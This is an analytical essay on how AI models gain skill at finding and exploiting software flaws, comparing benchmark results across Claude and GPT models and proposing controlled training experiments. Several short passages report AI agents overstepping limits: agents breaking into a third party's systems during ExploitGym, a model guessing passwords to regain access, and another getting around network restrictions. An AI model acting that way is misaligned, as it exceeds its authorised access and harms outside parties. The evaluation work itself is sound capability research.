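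The missing experiment would train at least two models of the same design on the same number of tokens. One would get the full data, and the other would get ordinary programming text in place of the security material. A third model, with an equal amount of randomly chosen text replaced, would show whether any difference came from removing the security material or just from changing the data. All three would then go through the same post-training on general coding tasks, with no security exercises.

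The researchers would test the models on the same flaws, all discovered after the training data ended. They would also test debugging and secure coding, because a model might fail at exploits simply from having become a worse programmer. Full exploits shouldn't be the only measure of success, since moderately capable models might all score zero. ExploitBench, a test that *Feyospace-v1* uses, divides the work into 16 automatically checked achievements in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. The researchers should also record which flaw each model used, because agents in *ExploitGym* sometimes got the hidden string through a different vulnerability from the one in their instructions.

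A small test could easily miss a real difference. Suppose the full-data model exploits 20 percent of the flaws and the filtered model 10 percent. With 100 flaws, and treating the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points, so the gap is only two standard errors wide. With 400 flaws it would be four.

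If the two models did equally well, ordinary programming knowledge would be enough, at least for flaws of that kind. If the filtered model did worse, the researchers could repeat the test with a short explanation of what an exploit is in the prompt. If the model then caught up, it would have lacked only the basic idea, like the programmers to whom Cohen explained viruses. If it caught up only after reading a detailed guide, it would have lacked the techniques that exploit writers have developed over decades. The researchers could also train copies of both models on the same security tasks. If the filtered copy caught up through this training alone, removing the texts would offer little protection against a developer who trains on such tasks.

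The biggest obstacle is model size. The full-data model must be able to write some exploits for the comparison to work, and training several models that capable from scratch would be very expensive. The modules that Roland and colleagues propose could lower the cost, since a single training run would produce a model that works with or without its security module. But security knowledge can leak into the rest of the model, so a failure to write exploits with the module switched off would be more informative than a success.

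## Tests on flaws the models could not have memorised

Testing a finished model on flaws it can't have read about is much cheaper than training one from scratch without security material. Such a test shows whether the model needs to have seen a record of the particular flaw, but not what it could do without any security texts.

In 2024, Fang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited most of the known flaws they tried when they gave it a description of each one, but few when they didn't. A description tells the model where to look, so the result suggested that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Evaluators have since built separate tests for the two skills and become more careful about what a model may remember.

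### How evaluators rule out memory

Once a flaw in popular software becomes public, text about it accumulates. The maker publishes a notice and a patch, researchers write explanations, and somebody may post a working exploit. A model that trained on these pages could reproduce the exploit from memory, and it would get the same score as a model that worked the exploit out. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days largely for this reason. Evaluators now have three ways to avoid the problem:

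- They can have the model search for zero-days.
- They can use flaws disclosed after the training data ended. These are easier to grade, because the evaluators already know the flaw, but the evaluators have to be sure of the dates.
- They can build a private network and leave no deliberate way in, so that there is no prepared solution for the model to have read.

These precautions ensure that a model can't have memorised the particular flaw or route being tested, but it may still remember similar ones or have practised on them. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the skill came from general programming or from targeted training.

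### Searching for zero-days

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a public effort to find bugs by feeding programs random input. A model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these projects, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on a five-tier scale. The scale runs from tier 1, where the program only crashes, to tier 5, where the model fully controls which instructions the program executes next.

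Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. The ten tier 5 targets were fully patched, so published exploits for old flaws shouldn't have worked on them. Ten out of 7,000 entry points is about 1 in 700, but this isn't the model's success rate at writing exploits, because many of the entry points probably have no exploitable flaw behind them.

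The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary network traffic. The bug came from two mistakes, one usually harmless and the other in code that seemed impossible to reach. Finding it required connecting the two, because the first mistake made the second reachable.

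Mythos Preview couldn't exploit every flaw it found. It discovered a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on a shared computer, but failed to write a working exploit.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. When Anthropic published its results in April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published digital fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had already made them. Outside security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent.

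Another Anthropic test, SCONE-bench, uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out according to their code. The model is given a contract's code and must find a flaw and use it to steal the money in a simulation. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe an updated version with 12 real exploits reported after January 1, 2026, the latest training-data cutoff of any tested model. With eight tries per contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model.

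Cheng and colleagues say that Mythos Preview leads largely because it was the only model to break every contract. The dollar figure may therefore depend more on how much money a few contracts held than on how much better the model was. The sample is also small. But the dates make it unlikely that the model had memorised the flaws, and nobody told it what was wrong with each contract. GPT-4 had done badly under those conditions.

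### More skill or more searching?

Mythos Preview may have found so many flaws partly because people paid for so many searches. Anthropic ran it a thousand times on OpenBSD for just under $20,000, and those runs produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

Suppose a single run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain flaw. A thousand independent runs then have a 63 percent chance of finding it. A weaker model with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run has only a 10 percent chance over a thousand runs, but it reaches 63 percent over ten thousand. A large budget can therefore pay for enough runs to make up for a weaker model, as long as that model has some chance of success.

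Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations. In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline, and in May it was 262 percent above. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, so the increase doesn't show how much better the new model was at finding vulnerabilities on the same budget.

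The security startup AISLE raised a related objection, reporting that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognizing one that somebody has already pointed out, especially for a model that also raises false alarms about patched code. AISLE's result is therefore good evidence that small models understand such flaws when shown them, but weaker evidence that they could have found them.

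Open models, whose weights anyone can download, may not be far behind the leading models. In its trends report, the AI Security Institute found that their lag in security skills was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It warned that this finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a library that many programs use to transfer data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its developers had reportedly used several AI scanners already. If those scans had already led to fixes for nearly every flaw that any model could find, curl is a poor test for comparing models.

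Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in searching is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. These objections weaken Anthropic's claim of a sudden leap in finding flaws, but not the view that general programming skill is enough to find them. AISLE's result arguably supports that view, since an ability that even small open models share is unlikely to depend on one company's special training.

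### From flaw to exploit

The evidence for a leap is much stronger for writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages. Carlini and colleagues report that it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. In 29 more attempts it gained control of a processor register, which falls short of a full exploit. These figures count attempts, not different flaws. Extra searching for flaws can't explain the change, because the flaws were already known.

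Two later experiments gave models patches. A patch shows which code changed, so an attacker can use it to work out the flaw and attack computers that don't have the patch yet. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The Windows flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended.

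A Firefox exploit counted only if it read a secret that the engine should have protected, and if it worked on the old version but failed on the patched one. A Windows exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of Anthropic's public models in the experiment.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
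| Firefox flaws triggered, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws triggered, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows flaws exploited | 0 | 8 |

Both models could usually make the program crash but differed mainly in what they could do next. This fits the earlier calculation for exploits with many steps. Opus 4.8 produced several of the parts needed for Windows exploits but couldn't combine them.

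The Windows test is also relevant to the prediction that models will do poorly on unfamiliar targets. Mythos Preview had no source code for Windows. It worked from the compiled program and an automatic reconstruction of the code that lacked most of the original names and structure, yet it exploited about as large a share of the flaws as it did in Firefox. But it also had a live copy of Windows that it could crash any number of times, so the test provides little evidence about software that a model can neither read nor run.

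Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these and fully exploited at least one for which Microsoft had rated exploitation unlikely. Human experts have often underestimated whether a flaw can be exploited, as Dullien noted years earlier.

ExploitBench, the test with 16 automatically checked achievements, measures how far a model gets from a crash towards an exploit. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built it from 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. To reach the upper tiers, it must escape the V8 sandbox, a barrier around the memory that holds a web page's data. At the top tier, it can run any code with the engine's privileges.

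Cheng and colleagues report that every tested model could reach or trigger the flaws. They ran the Anthropic models and sent the results to the benchmark's authors for checking. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard setup, though one succeeded on two flaws with its own specialized software.

These flaws are old enough that the models could have memorised exploits for them. At least one dates from 2023, and working exploits for it are public. But memorisation is a poor explanation for Mythos Preview's 21 successes, because the other models were probably trained on much of the same public material and still failed. It remains possible, since a stronger model may also have memorised more.

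OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench by September. OpenAI was concerned that material about the benchmark had contaminated the result, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution on these much more often than the older GPT‑5.6 Sol and produced far less text. During the test it also discovered two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit. The zero-days are better evidence than the perfect score, because nobody could have published a solution that depended on them.

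ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, with 898 patched flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and a wide range of open-source projects. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. In the standard test it has two hours, and some of the usual defenses are switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

That is 17 percent of all the tasks for Mythos Preview, but some of the flaws may not be exploitable. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that they thought 60 to 70 percent were. By that estimate, Mythos Preview solved 25 to 29 percent of the solvable tasks.

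It also got the hidden string in 69 tasks without using the intended flaw, and in some of them it may have found a way in that nobody had pointed out. Agents can also cheat to get the string. OpenAI describes an incident in which agents working on ExploitGym broke into a third party's systems. OpenAI then simulated the situation using the hardest tasks and decoy targets. GPT‑5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

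### Attacks on whole networks

A real attack often needs many steps on several computers, so the AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges as well as on single flaws. For its earlier ranges, experts arranged vulnerable machines and services into a chain that led to the goal. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

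In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished an average of 22 of the range's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial part. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version solved The Last Ones six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times.

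By the same arithmetic as for exploits, if every step were equally likely to succeed, a model would need to get each of the 32 steps right about 96 percent of the time to finish three runs in ten, and about 98 percent to finish six. With only ten attempts, the difference between three and six could also be due to chance.

Unlike these ranges, Zero Energy tests whether a model can find a route to the goal that nobody planted. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has stronger defenses than the other ranges. The AI Security Institute spent five months building it and expected it to remain difficult for some time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT‑5.6 Sol never did.

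GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with its twelfth run lost to an unrelated technical fault. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably above 78 percent. It was also faster, with a median time of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

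The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake gave them more access to internal systems than the institute intended, as if they already had a foothold in the network. The network had automatic defenses but no security staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT‑5.6 Sol still failed on the same range, so these advantages weren't enough by themselves.

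Other tests suggest that the newer models have improved more at breaking in than at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 percent on individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own experts reported that it had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular and OpenAI may have used "hardened" differently.

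### New flaws and new techniques

Even when a flaw is new, security researchers may already know its type or the technique used to exploit it. The FFmpeg flaw was a zero-day, but programmers have long known that a real value can collide with a marker. The FreeBSD exploit used a standard technique on a new flaw. If a model found or exploited flaws by a method nobody had described, that would be better evidence that it can go beyond its examples.

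Most of the findings look like new instances of known types of flaw. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said that it hadn't uncovered any new classes of vulnerability. This would fit a model that learned the main types of flaw from its training data and then searched for them thoroughly. It could also fit a model that works out flaws from first principles, because human researchers have studied browsers for decades and may have left few new classes to find.

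The clearest candidate for a new technique comes from ExploitBench. Public exploits for one of its V8 flaws worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee had privately discussed the approach it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that the model carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique."

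In the zero-day tests, a model couldn't have memorised the flaw, but it could have memorised the technique. Lee's example is nearly the reverse, since the flaw was public and the plan apparently wasn't. Lee's example is still consistent with Mozilla's finding, because a model can exploit a familiar kind of flaw in an unfamiliar way.

How much the model invented is still unclear. Two human experts had already thought of the plan, so someone who knew the existing methods well could come up with it. Mythos Preview's main advantage may have been that it could carry out a long and complicated plan without making a fatal mistake. Lee can vouch only for what is public, and Anthropic also trains its models on private data. This is also a single case, chosen for in-depth analysis.

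The behavior in Zero Energy is also suggestive. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute describes this as "original and experimental security research," a phrase Thesis9 quotes. But original experiments can still lead to a well-known kind of attack. GPT-5.4 also built its own tools for programming in Brainfuck, without inventing a new kind of programming.

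Anthropic has said that Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, shows no sign of developing novel offensive capabilities. This is compatible with Lee's remark, which concerns a different model, but Anthropic's claim depends on what counts as novel. Someone who sees an unpublished exploit plan as a clever arrangement of known parts could also say that Mythos Preview shows no novel capabilities. Researchers could get a firmer answer by taking a model whose training data ended before a technique became public and giving it a flaw that only this technique can exploit. To succeed, the model would have to work out the technique for itself.

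## What models can do when security training is left out

Tests on new flaws show what a finished model can do, but not how it learned to do it. A developer could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with security tasks and one without. Anthropic did something a little like this with Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. In the system card (a developer's report on a new model and its tests), Anthropic wrote, "We did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks." It thinks any security skill the model has probably comes from general improvements. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, the company presents the model's weakness at writing exploits as deliberate.

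The obvious comparison for Opus 5 is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5, the public version, is the same model with extra safeguards that block security work. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are close enough in general ability for the comparison to be useful, but Mythos 5 isn't a proper control because the two probably differ in more than their security training, and Anthropic hasn't published how.

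### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic ran its own security tests with the safeguards off, so the scores measure ability rather than willingness. Anthropic reports that in one exploit-writing test, the older Claude Opus 4.8 made at least partial progress in 68.8 percent of attempts without safeguards and in none with them.

The table gives results for four models. The OSS-Fuzz test used about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, and the model had to find a flaw in each without clues. On ExploitBench, which has 16 achievements on the way to a full exploit, each model had ten attempts at each of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

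| Result | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets crashed, percent | not given | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets fully controlled | not given | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: average achievements, out of 16 | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: full code execution, out of 410 attempts | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Anthropic's published figures for Opus 4.8 on the OSS-Fuzz targets conflict. In the Mythos 5 system card, 61.5 percent is the share of targets that Opus 4.8 crashed. In the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards, which the table follows, it is the share on which the model failed.

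Opus 5 and Mythos 5 crashed nearly the same number of targets, but Opus 5 took full control of only 4, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. With so few successes, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5 percent of the time even if the two models were equally good. Mythos 5 also did better on ExploitBench, which provides more data, but the gap was smaller there, with Opus 5 succeeding three times for every four successes by Mythos 5.

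The near-tie at finding flaws may also be partly due to the test's design. Anthropic chose entry points where someone had already found an input that causes a crash, so it knew each had a flaw to find. Mythos Preview crashed 76.7 percent of the same targets. Three strong models all scored between 76 and 80 percent, so the remaining targets may just be very hard, and the test can't show which model would do best on a wider range of flaws. It also covers only memory errors, not flaws like a login that accepts an empty password.

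Even so, Opus 5, which had no deliberate security training, found flaws about as well as Mythos 5 on this test and about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic evidently didn't think that leaving out the training was enough to make the model safe. It gave Opus 5 safeguards similar to Fable 5's, which block exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, though anyone may use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code.

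### From partial control to a working exploit

Anthropic's Firefox experiment shows more precisely where Opus 5 falls behind. Each model gets 250 attempts to exploit flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, starting from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. A model earns half credit for gaining control of a processor register and full credit for a working exploit. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

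| Model | At least partial control, percent of attempts | Working exploit, percent of attempts | Partial control turned into an exploit, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8 | 8.8 | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 87.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8 | 70.8 | 82 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 98 |

The figures for Mythos Preview come from a rerun, so they differ slightly from the 181 successes reported earlier.

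The close scores for partial control suggest that the early stages of exploitation also carry over from general training, and that the weakness is concentrated in the last stages. Anthropic instead takes the scores as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. That reading is odd because the models didn't have to find the crashes, and gaining control of a register is already part of exploiting a flaw.

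One explanation is that the last stages require skills that ordinary code rarely demonstrates. A model that was never trained on those skills may be able to describe the standard techniques from text it was trained on, but still apply them poorly.

Another explanation is that Opus 5 has the necessary skills but is less reliable than Mythos 5 at each step, so its errors add up. If ten equally difficult steps separated partial control from a working exploit, the last column of the table would correspond to a success rate per step of about 81 percent for Opus 4.8, 95 percent for Opus 5 and 99.8 percent for Mythos 5. But Opus 5's error rate of 5 percent would then be about 28 times Mythos 5's rate of 0.18 percent, which is a big difference between two models that program about equally well. Real steps also aren't equally difficult, and the totals would be the same if there were a single step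 that Opus 5 often didn't know how to do.

Judgment matters as well. The prompt tells the model which crash to start from, but the model has to work out which of the available crashes are useful and choose one to develop. Mythos 5 may do better partly because it gives up sooner on flaws that don't prove useful.

The time allowed per task may also matter. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write working exploits for hundreds of known flaws, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as approaching Mythos 5 when both had two hours per task. Anthropic also ran the test with six hours per task but doesn't say the same about those results. Each model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, which makes small differences between models harder to trust.

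### Attacks on networks

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 mostly disappears on the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, where the institute tested early versions of both models. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in eight of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 completed it in six of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to show that Opus 5 was better, but the results don't suggest that it was worse.

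A newer range, Doing Life, resembles The Last Ones but has some basic defenses: antivirus software on every machine, no outdated protocols, and digital signatures that prevent tampering with network traffic. By July, no model had completed all 23 steps. Opus 5 reached step 22, one further than either Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but on average it completed fewer steps than they did. On the industrial range, Cooling Tower, Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only one of the three to finish the range. The institute judged all three models similarly capable of attacking a small, weakly defended company network once inside it.

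This may be because these ranges seldom require the part of exploitation that Opus 5 is weak at. The institute builds them around weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who finds the same password on two machines doesn't have to take control of a program's memory. Much of the work is closer to everyday system administration, which a model can learn from ordinary documentation. If this is right, Opus 5 lacks a fairly narrow set of skills.

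Results on CyScenarioBench, a private set of attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, don't fully fit this explanation. Its scenarios also have many stages, but they include monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. On nine scenarios, Opus 5 averaged 33.7 percent, compared with 47.0 for Mythos 5, 24.4 for Opus 4.8 and 3.3 for Sonnet 5. So Opus 5 can fall behind Mythos 5 on long attacks too, perhaps when it has to adapt to a defender, but nine scenarios are too few to conclude much more.

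There is less outside evidence on Opus 5. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports on a test in which models attempt 100 private exercises, without source code or hints, on websites and the interfaces that programs use to communicate. By late November, Opus 5 had solved the most exercises, with 22, but Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 21 each, so the lead is too small to be meaningful. The ranking includes no Mythos model, and nobody outside the companies knows how much security practice most of the other models had. Still, a model whose developer left out security tasks was at least level with its best rivals on exercises it can't have memorized. BB Arena also offers such exercises for training AI models, so it has no commercial reason to make that training look unnecessary.

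### What Anthropic left in

Opus 5 still read plenty of security material in training. Anthropic describes the training data in the same general terms as it did for Mythos Preview, and again doesn't mention removing texts about attacks. The comparison therefore shows the effect of practice on security tasks, but not how Opus 5 would have done if it had never read about exploits.

The model's training data may have included descriptions of some of the flaws in the tests. The data runs to May 2026. By then, Firefox's developers had fixed the flaws in Firefox 147, Anthropic had published its own account of exploiting them, and Chrome's developers had fixed the ExploitBench flaws. Some of the improvement over Opus 4.8 could come from these descriptions, but they alone are unlikely to explain the rise from 2 to 99 full exploits on ExploitBench. The private exercises and cyber ranges don't have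 this problem.

The word "deliberately" also allows for some incidental security training. A large collection of ordinary coding tasks will include some that concern security, such as repairing a vulnerability or checking what users type into a form. Anthropic doesn't say whether it removed these or how it decided which to remove. Its statement clearly excludes a program of capture-the-flag exercises, but a model can learn a good deal about exploits by repairing the flaws they use.

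Opus 5 could also have practiced attacks by accident during training, as some people suspect Mythos Preview did. During Anthropic's internal use, an unfinished version of the model guessed common passwords to try to get back into a service that had accidentally logged it out. Opus 5 also occasionally tried to get around network restrictions to finish a user's task, though Anthropic's monitoring found such behavior in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it checked. These incidents happened while people were using the model, but if similar shortcuts worked during training on ordinary tasks, the training would have reinforced them.

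### A weaker model or a missing skill?

Lower general ability doesn't seem to explain why Opus 5 writes fewer exploits than Mythos 5. The Firefox experiment produced rates of 52 percent for Opus 5 and 88 percent for Mythos 5, but the differences between them on other tasks look too small to account for that gap, and some favor Opus 5. Anthropic considers the two models comparable on its AI research tasks, which demand a lot of programming. In one task, Opus 5 made a piece of low-level code 449 times faster, and Mythos 5 made it 431 times faster. In another, which involved speeding up already optimized code for training a language model, Opus 5 averaged a 14-fold improvement and Mythos 5 an 8-fold one. Mythos 5 was better at forecasting and at writing a compiler for a new language, where it passed 85.3 percent of the complex tests and Opus 5 passed 80.9 percent.

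But these tests may not measure the general ability that exploits require. Similarly, in biology, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests, and slightly better on some, yet Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model. If Mythos 5 is better at several difficult expert subjects, the missing security tasks can't be the only reason it is better at security. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes Opus 5's weakness in both subjects partly to avoiding the relevant training, but also writes that most tasks "do not require Mythos-level big model smell," which suggests that size plays a part.

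Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, so it may be smaller, though prices also depend on efficiency and on what customers will pay. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Opus 5.5 costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on every security test in its system card. If running costs are even a rough guide to size, exploit writing doesn't require an especially large model.

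Part of the gap also comes from habits rather than skill. In half of the ExploitBench attempts, the test software told a model to keep trying if it stopped early without a full exploit. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 achievements to 10.14. Anthropic reports a smaller rise for Mythos 5 in its system card, from 10.44 to 10.75, so the encouragement narrowed the gap between the two models by about a quarter. Opus 4.8 had a similar habit outside security. When asked to speed up a language model's training, it usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and did worse than Opus 4.7, although its best attempts were nearly as good. General post-training can shape this kind of persistence without involving exploits.

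General ability clearly accounts for much of a model's skill at attacks. Anthropic says that any security skill in Claude Sonnet 5, too, probably comes from its general capabilities rather than targeted training. Sonnet 5 never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, while Opus 5 did so 99 times. If neither model had targeted training, something else produced the whole difference. After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests, the institute similarly said that skill at attacks was increasingly emerging as a by-product of better autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder. However, the institute tests what models can do, so its results can't show how developers trained them.

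### What the Mythos models practiced

The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 depends on whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on security tasks, which it hasn't disclosed. The description of training in the Mythos 5 system card is nearly identical to the one for Opus 5, but it lacks the statement that Anthropic left out security tasks. The description for Mythos 5.1 doesn't mention security tasks either.

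Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had no targeted training. If the same is true of Mythos 5, its lead at writing exploits must come from something else, such as size, better judgment or greater reliability over many steps. Comparing the two models then can't show how much targeted training helps, because neither had any.

If Mythos 5 did practice, the practice explains at most the gap between the models, unless something else about Mythos 5 held it back. The gap is large on Firefox, where Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4 percent, but it is smaller on ExploitBench and almost zero on the cyber ranges. An omission from a system card is weak evidence, but it is at least a little suspicious that Anthropic makes the statement for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and not for its strongest security model.

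Under either assumption, Opus 5's results count against Beren Millidge's theory that most of Mythos Preview's skill came from practicing attacks. With the prompts to keep trying, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 achievements on ExploitBench. A few months later, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 without deliberate practice. Millidge could fairly reply that Mythos Preview was still much better at completing exploits, since it produced working ones in 70.8 percent of the Firefox attempts and took full control of 12 OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. His theory might hold for the last stages of an exploit even if it fails for the rest.

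Security practice may add skills beyond what ordinary code teaches, since training on the small set of CTF-Dojo practice records described earlier made open models better at security tasks. But those models started far below Opus 5. A few hundred examples may teach a weak model basic habits, such as how to explore a target with the usual tools, that a stronger one has already learned from ordinary programming.

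Opus 5.5 could have been a better test. In early September, Mythos 5.1 was substantially ahead of Opus 5 on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, ExploitGym and the Firefox experiment. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 had caught up with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model is better at finding vulnerabilities, so the tie may not have lasted.

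Anthropic said it left security tasks out of Opus 5's training, but it doesn't repeat this in its summary of Opus 5.5's security results. If it left them out again, general progress took the Opus models from well behind to level in two months, including at the last stages of an exploit. If it included them, that improvement would be some of the best evidence so far that models learn things from practicing security tasks that they don't learn from general training.

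## Do hazardous abilities rise with general ability?

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are only two models, and they differ in ways Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Other researchers have compared dozens of models to see whether those with more general ability also do better on hazardous tasks, as they should if general skill is enough.

The best-known comparison of hazardous and general ability comes from a paper on AI safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which of these tests measure safety and which mostly reward models for being more capable, because a company could use the second kind to present ordinary progress as safety work. Some of the tests covered hazardous knowledge and exploits.

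### One score for general ability

The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on general benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 12, on subjects such as common sense, school science, medicine and mathematics, for 27 base models (pretrained models without post-training) and 26 chat models.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
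3. Combine the rescaled scores into one general score per model.
4. Rank the models by general score and by hazard score, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

The general score is a weighted sum,

general score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂,

where the *z*'s are the rescaled benchmark scores and the *w*'s are weights whose squares add up to 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible. If all 12 weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score √12, or about 3.5. The actual chat models ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. This single number captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' scores and 78.3 percent in the base models'.

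The agreement between the rankings is Spearman's correlation. With *n* models and no ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five models.

| Model | General score | Security quiz, percent correct | Exploit test, percent solved |
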